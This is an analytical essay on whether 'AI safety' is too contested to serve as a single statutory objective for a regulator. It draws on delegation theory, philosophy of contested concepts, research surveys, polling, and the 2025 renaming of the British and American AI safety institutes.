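# Whether "AI safety" is too contested to serve as a single statutory objective

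## What a single statutory objective is for, and what it means to call one contested

"AI safety" is the usual name for the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. People who use the phrase have very different harms in mind, such as a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm, hiring software that rejects applicants by race, a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, or a future system that its makers cannot switch off. Governments have founded AI safety institutes, and legislators have begun to write the term into bills. Many of those bills involve delegation, in which a legislature transfers decisions to an unelected body.

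Advisers have long told legislatures to delegate only under a clear statutory objective, a purpose that the law sets for the regulator and that others can use to judge its conduct. Some critics think "AI safety" is too contested to serve as one. Others think that careful drafting, or the ordinary practice of safety law, resolves the difficulty. The answer depends largely on what the objective is supposed to achieve and what "contested" means.

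### Why outsiders must be able to check the objective

Two leading theorists of delegation think that a regulator's greater knowledge, though the obvious reason to give it power, is not a sufficient one. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, observes that elected politicians write very detailed tax policy, and that ministries and parliamentary committees hire experts when they need them. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, makes a similar point in *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, an essay for The Regulatory Review. He argues that experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to politicians.

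Politicians cannot easily make promises that outlast them. One parliamentary majority cannot bind the next, and few politicians gain from a policy whose benefits arrive after the next election. Majone illustrates the problem with public utilities. Once a company has sunk its money into pipes or power lines, politicians can win votes by forcing its prices below cost, and a company that foresees this will not build. Nearly thirty American states created utility commissions between 1907 and 1922, and some economic historians think they did so to keep city politicians from forcing prices down in this way.

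The same problem is worse in monetary policy. Tucker (2020), in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, notes that a president or finance minister who controlled the creation of money could inflate away the government's debts instead of asking the legislature for taxes. Legislators therefore give that control to a central bank that ministers cannot direct from day to day.

Tucker argues that concern for reputation makes central bankers more likely than ministers to keep the promise. Officials who care about the esteem of the public and their peers can earn it by delivering the mandate that legislators gave them. This works only if outsiders can tell whether the officials have delivered. As Tucker writes, "Ostensibly committing to something vague or indeterminate is hardly commitment at all."

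An inflation target fits this account best. Tucker compares three ways of instructing a central bank. Legislators could tell it to maintain price stability and full employment over the medium to long term, which is a loose standard. They could fix a formula for the interest rate, which is a rule for the instrument. Or they could require a stated annual inflation rate, on a stated definition, which he calls a rule for the objective. Tucker favours the third. The bank keeps its discretion over interest rates, and anyone can check the published figures to see whether it has met the target. Legislators can also explain the target to voters, whereas he doubts that they could explain the "equilibrium real interest rate" on which most of the formulas depend. His example of a loose standard in bank regulation uses the language of safety, requiring banks to hold capital "adequate to remain safe and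 sound in stressed states of the world".

Tucker's book *Unelected Power* (2018) turns this reasoning into a list of conditions, which *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, on the economics site Money and Banking, reprints. Legislators should hand a policy to an insulated agency only after wide public debate, and only if all of the following hold:

1. They can specify the goal.
2. Society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost.
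3. Politicians have trouble committing credibly to the policy.
4. The agency's instruments can be expected to work, and there are experts outside it who know the field.
5. The agency will not have to make big choices about distribution or about society's values.
6. The legislature is able to oversee both the agency and the scheme as a whole.
7. The society can bestow the kind of esteem that keeps officials to their task.

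Tucker adds that outsiders must be able to monitor the objective and legislators must be able to understand it, and that a law with several objectives should rank them so that the agency knows which takes priority when they conflict.

The conditions about settled preferences and value choices are the difficult ones for AI. A value choice is a decision that facts alone cannot settle, such as whose injury matters more or how much risk a benefit justifies. In the Regulatory Review essay, Tucker writes that nobody seriously campaigns for high and volatile inflation or for more financial crises, while opinion on environmental policy is deeply split. He concludes that many fields have too little consensus about purposes to justify an insulated agency at all.

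Majone also wants narrow objectives, because they let the public hold an agency accountable for its results. He pays more attention to what happens when an agency's decisions affect other policy areas. An environmental measure may lead to job losses, and a merger ruling may shape industrial policy. He thinks elected politicians should then resolve the conflict of values openly. His model is Germany, where the economics minister may overrule the Federal Cartel Office when it blocks a merger, but must first obtain an opinion from a separate independent commission. Ministers rarely overrule the office. Majone also relies on a duty to give reasons, public participation and review by courts, none of which depends on a precise objective. On his account, good procedure can make up for some vagueness in the mandate. Tucker is stricter, but his seven conditions apply only to agencies insulated from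 both the executive and the legislature. An office inside a ministry, whose head the minister can dismiss, does not have to meet them.

The inflation target fits the theory less well than it seems to. The Federal Reserve, not Congress, set the American figure, and Tucker complains that it discussed the choice privately with members of Congress instead of consulting the public. Majone, writing as the European Central Bank was starting up, thought national preferences about inflation differed too much for ministers to agree on a precise target. So even "price stability" may become checkable only after unelected officials have made a choice that the theory reserves for legislators.

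Central banks also try to stop the financial system from collapsing, a task closer to what an AI safety regulator would do. Money and Banking explains that outsiders find this work much harder to judge because American law sets no numerical target for it, the relevant information is often confidential to particular banks, and officials settle a good deal with foreign regulators in closed meetings. Success also means that a rare disaster doesn't happen, so a quiet year proves little. Legislators could help by capping the expected frequency of crises over a given period, as Tucker suggests, but they would then have to say publicly how many crises they would accept.

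An AI safety mandate that failed Tucker's test would not be unusual, because his conditions describe good practice and legislatures often don't follow them. He estimates that many independent regulators, perhaps most, have several vague objectives of equal rank, and American courts have come to enforce only loosely the constitutional requirement that such laws contain an "intelligible principle."

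### Four defects a statutory word can have

People who call a statutory word unclear may be complaining about any of four defects, and the remedies differ.

A word is ambiguous if it has two separate meanings, and defining it removes the ambiguity. The German *Sicherheit* can mean safety from accidents or security against attack, so a drafter who uses it may have to say which.

A word is vague if it has one meaning but no sharp boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* gives the example of a bald tyre. No one can say which lost molecule of rubber makes a tyre bald, but a law that sets a minimum tread depth settles nearly every case. Legislators often choose vague words on purpose. A rule against careless driving cannot be as precise as a speed limit, because people drive carelessly in too many ways for any single measurement to cover.

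Other words, including some that look purely descriptive, require value judgments to apply. The same encyclopedia entry discusses *Garner v Burr*, an English case of 1951. Lawrence Burr had fitted iron wheels to a chicken coop and towed it along a road behind his tractor, when the law forbade vehicles without pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him, but the appeal court held that the coop was a vehicle for the purposes of the Act, since iron wheels damage roads. A dictionary definition of "vehicle" could not settle the case, because the courts had to weigh the purpose of protecting roads against the principle that criminal law should give plain warning.

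If applying the word "vehicle" can require a value judgment, applying "safe" certainly can, and it would be silly to reject a statutory word for that reason alone. The size of the judgment is what matters. Whether a chicken coop counts as a vehicle is a small question compared with how many deaths a useful technology may cause, which is the sort of question that insulated agencies should not decide under Tucker's conditions.

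The remaining defect, if it is one, is that a concept can be essentially contested. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher Gallie (1956) described concepts "the proper use of which inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". He imagined a championship with no points and no referees, in a game something like skittles. Each team bowls in its own style, relying on speed, direction or swerve, and its supporters call it the true champions because they think it plays the game best. The supporters disagree about what counts as good play as well as about which team achieves it. Nobody can settle the argument, but it isn't just confusion, since each side has real evidence for its view.

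Gallie thought that art, democracy and social justice work in this way. Such a concept expresses approval of some achievement. The achievement has several parts, which people can rank differently, and it may change unpredictably with circumstances. Each party also knows that others use the word differently and has some grasp of why. Democracy, for example, may mean chiefly the power to remove governments, equal access to office, or active participation by citizens, and no definition will make the supporters of one ranking give way to the others.

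Waldron, in *Is the Rule of Law an Essentially Contested Concept (in Florida)?*, distinguishes essentially contested concepts from vague ones. People are unsure how to apply a vague word to borderline cases, such as whether to call a colour between blue and green "blue", but they disagree about the central cases of an essentially contested concept. Some people consider the United States the model of a democracy, for example, while others consider it a poor example of one. Waldron borrows the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between a concept, which is what the parties are arguing about, and a conception, which is one party's account of it. People with rival conceptions of democracy still share the concept, which is why they are disagreeing rather than talking about different things.

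The label "essentially contested" is easy to misuse. Waldron searched American law reviews and found writers applying it to bankruptcy, boycotts, motherhood, harm and several dozen other things, often meaning only that people argue about them a great deal. Gallie's test was stricter. To distinguish an essentially contested concept from a confused one, he also required that the rival users all acknowledge the authority of a common original, and that their competition plausibly help to sustain or develop what was valuable in it. In a later essay, *The Rule of Law as an Essentially Contested Concept* (2021), Waldron stresses that meeting this test does not make a concept worse, because the long argument over the rule of law has enriched the ideal.

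"AI safety" easily meets Gallie's earlier conditions. It is a term of approval, it has several parts that people rank differently, its content changes with the technology, and its users know that others dispute their use of it. A common original is harder to find. Some users look back to the safety engineering of aircraft and medicines, some to civil rights law, and some to a literature about machines that escape human control. If these groups acknowledge no shared model, then under Gallie's framework the phrase would be a confused one covering several concepts, and the sensible response would be to give each concept its own name. It is too early to say whether competition between the groups is doing any good.

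The diagnosis matters less for a legislator than it might seem. Tucker wants a scoring system, and Gallie's championship has none. But a legislature can write one conception of safety into a statute by defining the term "for the purposes of this Act", and a regulator can enforce that definition while philosophers still dispute what safety really means. The difficulty arises when legislators enact the concept without defining it and leave someone else to choose the conception.

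### The claim in three strengths

The strong form of the claim tested here is that "AI safety" has no agreed meaning. On this view, people who use the phrase are working on different projects. A regulator required to pursue it could justify almost any programme of work, or change programmes without breaking the law, and no outsider could say that the regulator had failed.

In its moderate form, the claim is that "AI safety" has a core meaning but is contested beyond it. Hardly anyone would call a model safe if it helped a stranger kill thousands of people. But somebody must still decide whether safety also covers discrimination, and how to weigh a small chance of disaster against nearly certain benefits. These are major value judgments, and a legislature that enacts only the phrase "AI safety" leaves them to whoever applies the law.

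The weak form of the claim is that a mandate for AI safety delegates value choices, but no more than laws on medicines, food or factories always have. Someone who holds this view may still want tighter drafting, but has no reason to treat AI as a special case. Many defenders of a single mandate could agree with this view.

The verdict may well differ from one statute to another, because drafters can narrow the phrase as far as they like. Any safety mandate, whether for AI or for anything else, leaves five questions that somebody has to answer:

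1. Which harms count? An inflation target concerns a defined measure of prices and nothing else. For AI the candidates run from fraud and lost privacy to mass death.
2. How large must the harm be? Drafters can count a single injury, or they can set a floor, as the American bills on catastrophic risk do with a number of casualties or a sum of damage.
3. How likely must the harm be, and how must the AI system have caused it? A chatbot that repeats a library book and a system that plans an attack unaided both play some part in what follows. Where a harm has never happened, its probability is an estimate on which experts may differ widely.
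4. How much risk is acceptable? Only someone prepared to forbid the technology can ask for none. Everyone else has to weigh the benefits, the cost of further precautions, and the fact that the people who bear the risk may not be the people who gain.
5. Who decides? Whatever legislators leave open passes to an agency, a court, an auditor or the company itself, much as the choice of an inflation figure passed to the Federal Reserve.

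## Catastrophic and present-day harms: what "AI safety" covers

Researchers who have tried to define AI safety disagree about which harms it covers. Some count every harm an AI system can cause, others count only catastrophes, and others count only the kinds of injury and damage that safety engineers have traditionally tried to prevent. The definition would determine whether a regulator's staff addressed biased hiring software or biological weapons.

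### Rival definitions

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the widest definition in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025). In their view, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. Work on bias, privacy and misinformation therefore belongs to the field as fully as work on terrorism or on machines that escape human control. The definition still excludes some work on AI, such as research on who may legitimately hold power over others through AI and most work on using AI to make life better.

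Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against two narrower definitions that they consider common. One confines AI safety to catastrophic risks from future systems, and the other treats it as a branch of safety engineering. They ask whether each definition explains what existing research has in common, and whether adopting it would help reduce harm.

They argue that the catastrophe-only definition describes existing research poorly, because most technical researchers experiment on present-day models with methods that apply to harms of any size. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. The engineering definition leaves out research unsuited to engineering methods, such as philosophical work on whether an intelligent machine would have reason to harm people. Either definition would also lead funders and policymakers to ignore some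 people who know how to reduce harm.

One worry is that a wide definition would draw effort away from preventing catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this work would still come first, but only if it did the most to reduce harm, and they suspect that it would not.

Their reply is more convincing for a research field than for a regulator. Funders can back projects on many different harms and change course when one disappoints. A regulator with a duty to reduce all AI harms would have to weigh a small chance of mass death against, say, thousands of unfair loan refusals, and expertise about AI can't settle how to do that. Tucker wants legislators to make this sort of value choice.

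*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) begins with an older meaning of "safe" from safety science, the discipline behind safe aircraft and power stations. In that field, a system is usually called safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health has mostly meant death, bodily injury and severe psychological damage.

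They argue that people who work on AI have stretched this meaning through "concept creep", the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual broadening of what words about harm mean. One of his examples is "bullying", which in the 1970s meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a more powerful child against a weaker one. It later came to cover milder acts, such as one-off or unintentional ones, and new settings, such as offices and the internet.

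According to Fearnley and Habli, "safety" now covers milder harms, such as the anxiety or loneliness that a chatbot or a social media feed may worsen. It also covers new kinds of harm, including systemic injustices, such as biased lending and the erosion of democracy, and existential risk, the danger that AI will cause human extinction or permanently end human control over the future.

If they are right, both sides of the current argument have moved away from the original meaning, though not equally far. An AI-assisted attack with a pathogen would kill people, which is a harm to health under the oldest definition. The new elements in existential risk are the loss of human control and the scale. A statute about mass casualties is therefore closer to traditional safety law than one about loss of control or discrimination.

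Fearnley and Habli do not say whether widening the meaning of "safety" is good or bad overall. It pushes developers to state which harms they have considered when they argue that a system is acceptably safe. But if everything is a safety issue, the word no longer helps anyone decide what to do.

Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, suggests that politicians keep using the term "AI safety" because its looseness is useful. He calls it a "boundary object", something that different groups can cooperate over while each understands it in its own way. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for instance, brought civil rights, lost jobs and biosecurity together under the heading of safe AI.

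Wang contrasts two American documents to show how widely the meanings of "AI safety" differ. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights asked for independent audits and limits on the use of data, and it treated discrimination as a matter of safety. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, was mainly about models that could cause mass casualties or huge financial losses. A model could be safe in either sense but not the other. For example, one that is useless to terrorists may still reject job applicants by race.

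This looseness helps a bill win votes, because each faction can read its own concerns into the text. It helps much less afterwards, when officials have to decide what the bill requires.

Some people who worry about the harms AI systems already cause do not want a safety mandate to cover them. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, draws on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of civil rights policy under President Truman. Truman's administration promised Black Americans safety from "lawless violence", and reformers ended up modernising police forces instead of challenging the violence of the state. Chen fears that critics of surveillance and of weakened workers' rights will likewise be left with routine audits and reporting requirements. Adding discrimination or job losses to a list of safety harms would not satisfy this objection.

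Companies also help define "safety". In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed 75 safety documents from three leading chatbot developers. They found that the companies spread responsibility across themselves, their users and governments without making clear who was accountable.

### Narrow and broad mandates

Outsiders can describe the job of an agency with a narrow mandate. Fearnley and Habli quote the technology journalist Reed Albergotti, who compares AI safety with the work of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects American workers from physical harm. He asks readers to imagine that the agency also had to prevent workplace discrimination and find ways to keep laid-off workers. The philosopher John Tasioulas similarly complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under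 the sun". An agency with so many aims can nearly always point to progress on one of them.

Supporters of a broad mandate answer that separating the harms hides their common causes. If the same flaw in a model produces both hate speech and weapons advice, it seems wasteful to have two agencies look for it. That is a good reason for agencies to share staff and test results, but it doesn't show that they need a single objective. Legislators could separate the aims by giving the narrow one its own name, as researchers have sometimes done. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) used the term "existential safety" and acknowledged that it neglected many other safety and social issues.

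A narrow mandate is easier to state than a broad one, but its success is harder to observe, as with the prevention of financial crises. Unfair loan refusals and chatbot-related injuries, by contrast, leave records that someone can count. So when people defend narrow mandates as easier to measure, I think their argument is weaker than it looks, or at least combines two separate claims.

Some present-day harms are harder to count, however. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe a common complaint that AI ethics calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" often give engineers nothing specific to build. A broad mandate would have to define those words too.

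The better argument for a narrow mandate is that some harms are irreversible and so call for a regulator that acts before they occur. A court can compensate a person who lost a job to a biased algorithm, but it cannot compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic or restore human control over a system that resists being switched off.

Many victims of present-day harms, though, cannot get compensation in practice. Wang cites a speech from the time of the 2023 summit in which Kamala Harris, then vice president, described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Wang takes up the implied question, "safety for whom?" Discussions of existential risk treat humanity as a single potential victim, whereas automated hiring and welfare systems harm particular groups, often poor people and racial minorities. These systems can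 cause harm while working as their operators intend, so a regulator that looks only for malfunctions and attacks would miss it.

Defenders of a narrow mandate can reply that a catastrophe law would not weaken existing laws on discrimination, privacy and fraud, but this is true only if it leaves those laws in force. American federal law can override, or preempt, state law, and the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) notes that current federal proposals divide over whether states should keep their authority over AI. If Congress passed a safety law limited to catastrophes and also barred states from regulating chatbots or privacy, people would have less protection than before. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites polling in which 81% of likely voters said that Congress should not stop states from passing or enforcing their own laws on children's online safety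 and privacy.

### How deep the split runs

The academic literature focuses less on catastrophe than the public debate does. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them into eight groups by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including the papers on superintelligence and extinction. They conclude that AI safety mostly continues the ordinary work of making technology reliable, and that equating it with preventing extinction is a mistake. If everyone accepted that AI safety grew out of this work, safety engineering could be the common original that Gallie's test requires.

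However, their method favours this conclusion. They searched databases for words beginning with "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", which brings in much general machine learning research. They also stopped searching in November 2023 and left out online forums and most unreviewed papers, where people who study catastrophic risk publish much of their work.

In a later study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh gathered 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, this time including unreviewed work from laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored how much each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of the results by hand.

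Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged from the other field. Only 32 were openly confrontational, and ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores cannot distinguish refusal from specialisation. Someone who writes about bias in loan decisions has no particular reason to discuss machines that resist shutdown.

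The study's comparison of what AI ethics and AI safety researchers want is more useful. Both groups worry about opaque models, poor benchmarks and weak governance, but ethics researchers want governance mainly to establish who is liable, while safety researchers want it mainly to make systems robust. Papers that engage closely with the other field often discuss how to build human values into a model. Confrontational papers question whether anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target, which is much the same question legislators face if they want a single objective.

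Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest co-authorship chains between the fields, but the figure was still about 53% when the researchers shuffled the field labels at random. Most of that concentration therefore comes from a few prolific authors and would exist without any divide between the fields.

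Another of their figures also suggests that the split is less complete. Judging by the keywords in their papers, 51% of these 4,564 authors had done some work touching each field. Researchers in the two fields mostly work apart, but that separation is weak evidence that they hold incompatible views.

A more heated dispute is over whether talk of extinction distracts people from present-day harms, as critics have long argued. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered survey experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about existential risks. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing.

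The existential-risk stories made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, they lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment, where participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and the impact of the two as about equal.

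*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a reply from the side more worried about catastrophe, cites the study as proof that the distraction claim is untrue. That goes too far, because the experiments measured what survey participants thought after reading a few headlines, while the critics' complaint is also about money, talent and political attention. Even if people can worry more about one harm without worrying less about another, a regulator with a hundred inspectors has to divide them between the two.

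American polls from 2026 likewise find majorities worried about both kinds of harm. *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems and 84% wanted Congress to address the risk of losing control of AI. Democrats and Republicans differed by only two to six points on the main safety questions.

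Questions about present-day harms also produce large majorities. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy and 13% said it helps. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that only 17% expect AI to be good for mental health.

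In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,330 people, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans.

A voter can give all of these answers at once, so they do not show which harm a regulator should tackle first. Support is nearly uniform across the safety proposals, which may mean that respondents are endorsing caution in general. There is also some reason to doubt how strongly people feel about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), a group of campaigners and policy researchers, argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises when messages focus on jobs, relationships and mental health.

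### Whether agreement about mass death is enough

Supporters of a narrow mandate could try to avoid these disputes by having legislators tell the regulator only to prevent mass death. People argue over whether a biased hiring tool is unsafe, but everyone agrees that mass death is terrible, so this objective seems uncontested. Tucker relies on similar agreement in his defence of independent central banks.

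This argument is partly right. A statute about mass death does settle which harms count, and a regulator that spent its budget on loan decisions would clearly break its mandate. But people who agree that an outcome is bad can still disagree about how urgent or likely it is, and what they would give up to avoid it.

They certainly disagree about urgency. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. They thought the subject was taking up attention that present risks deserved, not that human extinction was unimportant. A later paper, *Big bang, low bar*, disagreed with them. A legislature that funds a catastrophe regulator by statute takes a side in that dispute.

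Estimates of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe differ widely. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) disputes two publications from 2025 that, in his account, treat the destruction or obsolescence of humanity as almost certain. Two regulators could therefore both say they were trying to prevent mass death and still act very differently. One who thought catastrophe almost certain would try to halt development, while one who thought the risk negligible might only ask companies for an annual report.

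Experts' estimates of the probability of human extinction range from negligible to near certain, so somebody has to decide how cautious to be, and that decision is partly about values. A defender might answer that probability is a question of fact, which legislatures can delegate to experts. That works for aircraft parts, because engineers have long records of failures, but there is no such record for human extinction.

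The sharpest disagreements are about trade-offs. According to the AI Policy Institute, in April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software, to a vetted group of defensive partners. A restriction like this keeps a dangerous tool from attackers, but also from defenders outside the group. The case also shows that existing systems can pose severe risks.

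Open models, which anyone can download and modify, raise a similar problem. Some of the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined in 2026 favour releasing models in stages to limit misuse, while others warn that restrictions leave too much control with a few companies. People also disagree about export controls on chips. Supporters hope to keep a rival from getting dangerous systems, but Wang points out that rising tension with China may add to existential risk.

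Even a large majority in favor of caution does not settle how much the law should require of developers. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 82% of voters said companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. Current federal proposals differ on whether developers must submit their most capable models for review before release or may do so voluntarily.

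## Security and ethics: how a safety body's purpose can change without a new law

Ministers in Britain and the United States have changed what their AI safety institutes work on without passing a law. Britain renamed its institute at the same time, replacing "safety" with "security". The two words overlap in everyday English, but in a regulator's instructions they refer to different sources of harm. Replacing one with the other can also change whom the regulator protects, how much the public may know and which officials are in charge. In both countries, concerns usually called "AI ethics", such as bias, became a lower priority with the change.

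### Accident, attack and injustice

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by intent: an AI system is safe if it avoids causing unintended harm, and secure if it withstands deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. In the paper's example, Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She adds a checksum, a number that Bob can recompute from the message to see whether anything has changed. But an eavesdropper, Eve, can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so Alice also needs a code that depends on a secret key.

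Lin and colleagues treat bias as a safety problem, so a medical system may be unsafe even if no hacker can breach it. People who work on AI ethics often see the harm instead in what a system's owners want it to do. Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, has argued that people use unchecked technology to pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights and democracy. Albergotti reports in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (2024) that she counts protection against this as part of safety.

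Suppose a bank uses software to decide who gets a loan. A safety engineer would check whether it makes mistakes, perhaps because the economy has changed since it was trained. A security specialist would look for fraudsters feeding it false data. An ethicist might ask whether the bank should score people by neighbourhood at all, even if the software works as the bank intends. They would also disagree about disclosure. The engineer would want to publish a fault so that other banks could fix theirs, the security specialist would keep it quiet until the bank had repaired it, and the ethicist would want rejected applicants to see the reasons. A government that cared mainly about fraudsters would probably staff a safety body with police or intelligence officers, who have little experience of discrimination cases.

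These aims are not always separable. If an attacker takes over a self-driving car and crashes it, a security failure has caused a safety failure. An attacker who talks a chatbot out of its restrictions exploits the chatbot's tendency to comply, which Lin and colleagues regard as a safety flaw. The aims can also conflict. Openness about how a model works helps engineers find its faults but also helps attackers, and training a model to resist attacks can make it less accurate or less fair to ordinary users.

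Governments also use "AI security" more broadly than Lin and colleagues do. Their definition covers protecting the AI system from attackers, but ministers usually want to protect the country from people who misuse AI. If a terrorist gets help with a weapon from an unrestricted model, nobody has attacked the model, but ministers would still call this a security problem. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put malicious use under safety instead. Replacing "safety" with "security" therefore doesn't by itself settle what officials should work on.

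### The renamed institutes

The American AI Safety Institute, an office in the Department of Commerce, began with a broad remit. Albergotti wrote in March 2024 that it included everything from nuclear weapons to privacy to workforce skills. Nelson told him that this breadth matched American policy, which had treated young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers as safety matters. She contrasted this approach with the British institute's narrower focus on technical problems in future advanced systems.

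Some people who worried about extinction disliked the breadth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about the risk for more than a decade, wanted different names for keeping AI from killing everyone and for making bank loans fair. Someone who attended a meeting of the White House's AI advisory committee that month told Albergotti of a separate concern that conservatives would come to see AI safety as "woke AI".

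Britain changed its institute first. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns, and said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

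Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. If so, the announcement mostly described existing practice. But one critic quoted by UKAuthority, a public-sector news site, was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias from the institute's scope and might fail to address harms it had promised to tackle. AI Now, a research institute critical of the technology industry, objected to the defence partnership, arguing that the most advanced models bring their own security weaknesses into military use.

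Ten days after the speech, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department would deal with bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He added that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Lin and colleagues would call a risk from the models themselves a safety risk, since no one need intend it. The security institute's remit therefore still covered loss of control of AI, as well as some present-day harms, such as fraud. Kyle left out bias, a harm that may involve neither crime nor loss of control. Fearnley and Habli describe the meaning of "safety" gradually expanding, but Kyle narrowed it in a single speech.

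In July 2026 the prime minister broke up Kyle's old department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The Cabinet Office is also responsible for getting the civil service to use more AI. The AI Security Institute now says its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by ...". That phrase is broad enough that a future minister could bring bias back into the institute's remit without renaming it again.

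On 3 June 2025, U.S. commerce secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the old institute as an office for understanding AI's risks and advising on how to reduce them. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

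CAISI would still test models under voluntary agreements with their developers, but was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" could exclude loss of control, which Kyle had kept. Lutnick also told the centre to look for hidden flaws in adversaries' AI systems, oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and help secure American dominance of international standards. The office assessing American products for danger would therefore also defend them against foreign regulators.

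Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from an American advocacy group, MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw a turn from reducing long-term risks towards speed and global competitiveness. Lutnick's list gives some support to both readings. Some months earlier, Chris Sestito, who runs an AI security company, had told Axios that government efforts up to then had been "largely ineffective anyway" (*Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*). If he was right, the change of name matters less than either side supposed.

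The two cases are weak evidence against a statutory objective for AI safety, because neither institute had one. Ministers could redirect both because no law defined the institutes' purpose, so supporters of a statute can cite the same events in its favour. But a statute with only "AI safety" as its objective would have done little to stop Kyle, who could have argued that weapons and crime were the most urgent safety problems. To stop him, Parliament would have had to name bias in the law, and so settle the dispute about which harms count.

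### The June 2026 order and the export controls

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its text in the Federal Register does not contain the word "safety". The order gives officials sixty days to develop a classified test of how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The designation does not depend on biological or chemical weapons, which Lutnick had put on CAISI's list a year earlier.

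Trump's AI executive order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in May, though Axios, in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, calls the June version slimmed-down. Trump said of the earlier draft that he did not want to threaten America's lead over China.

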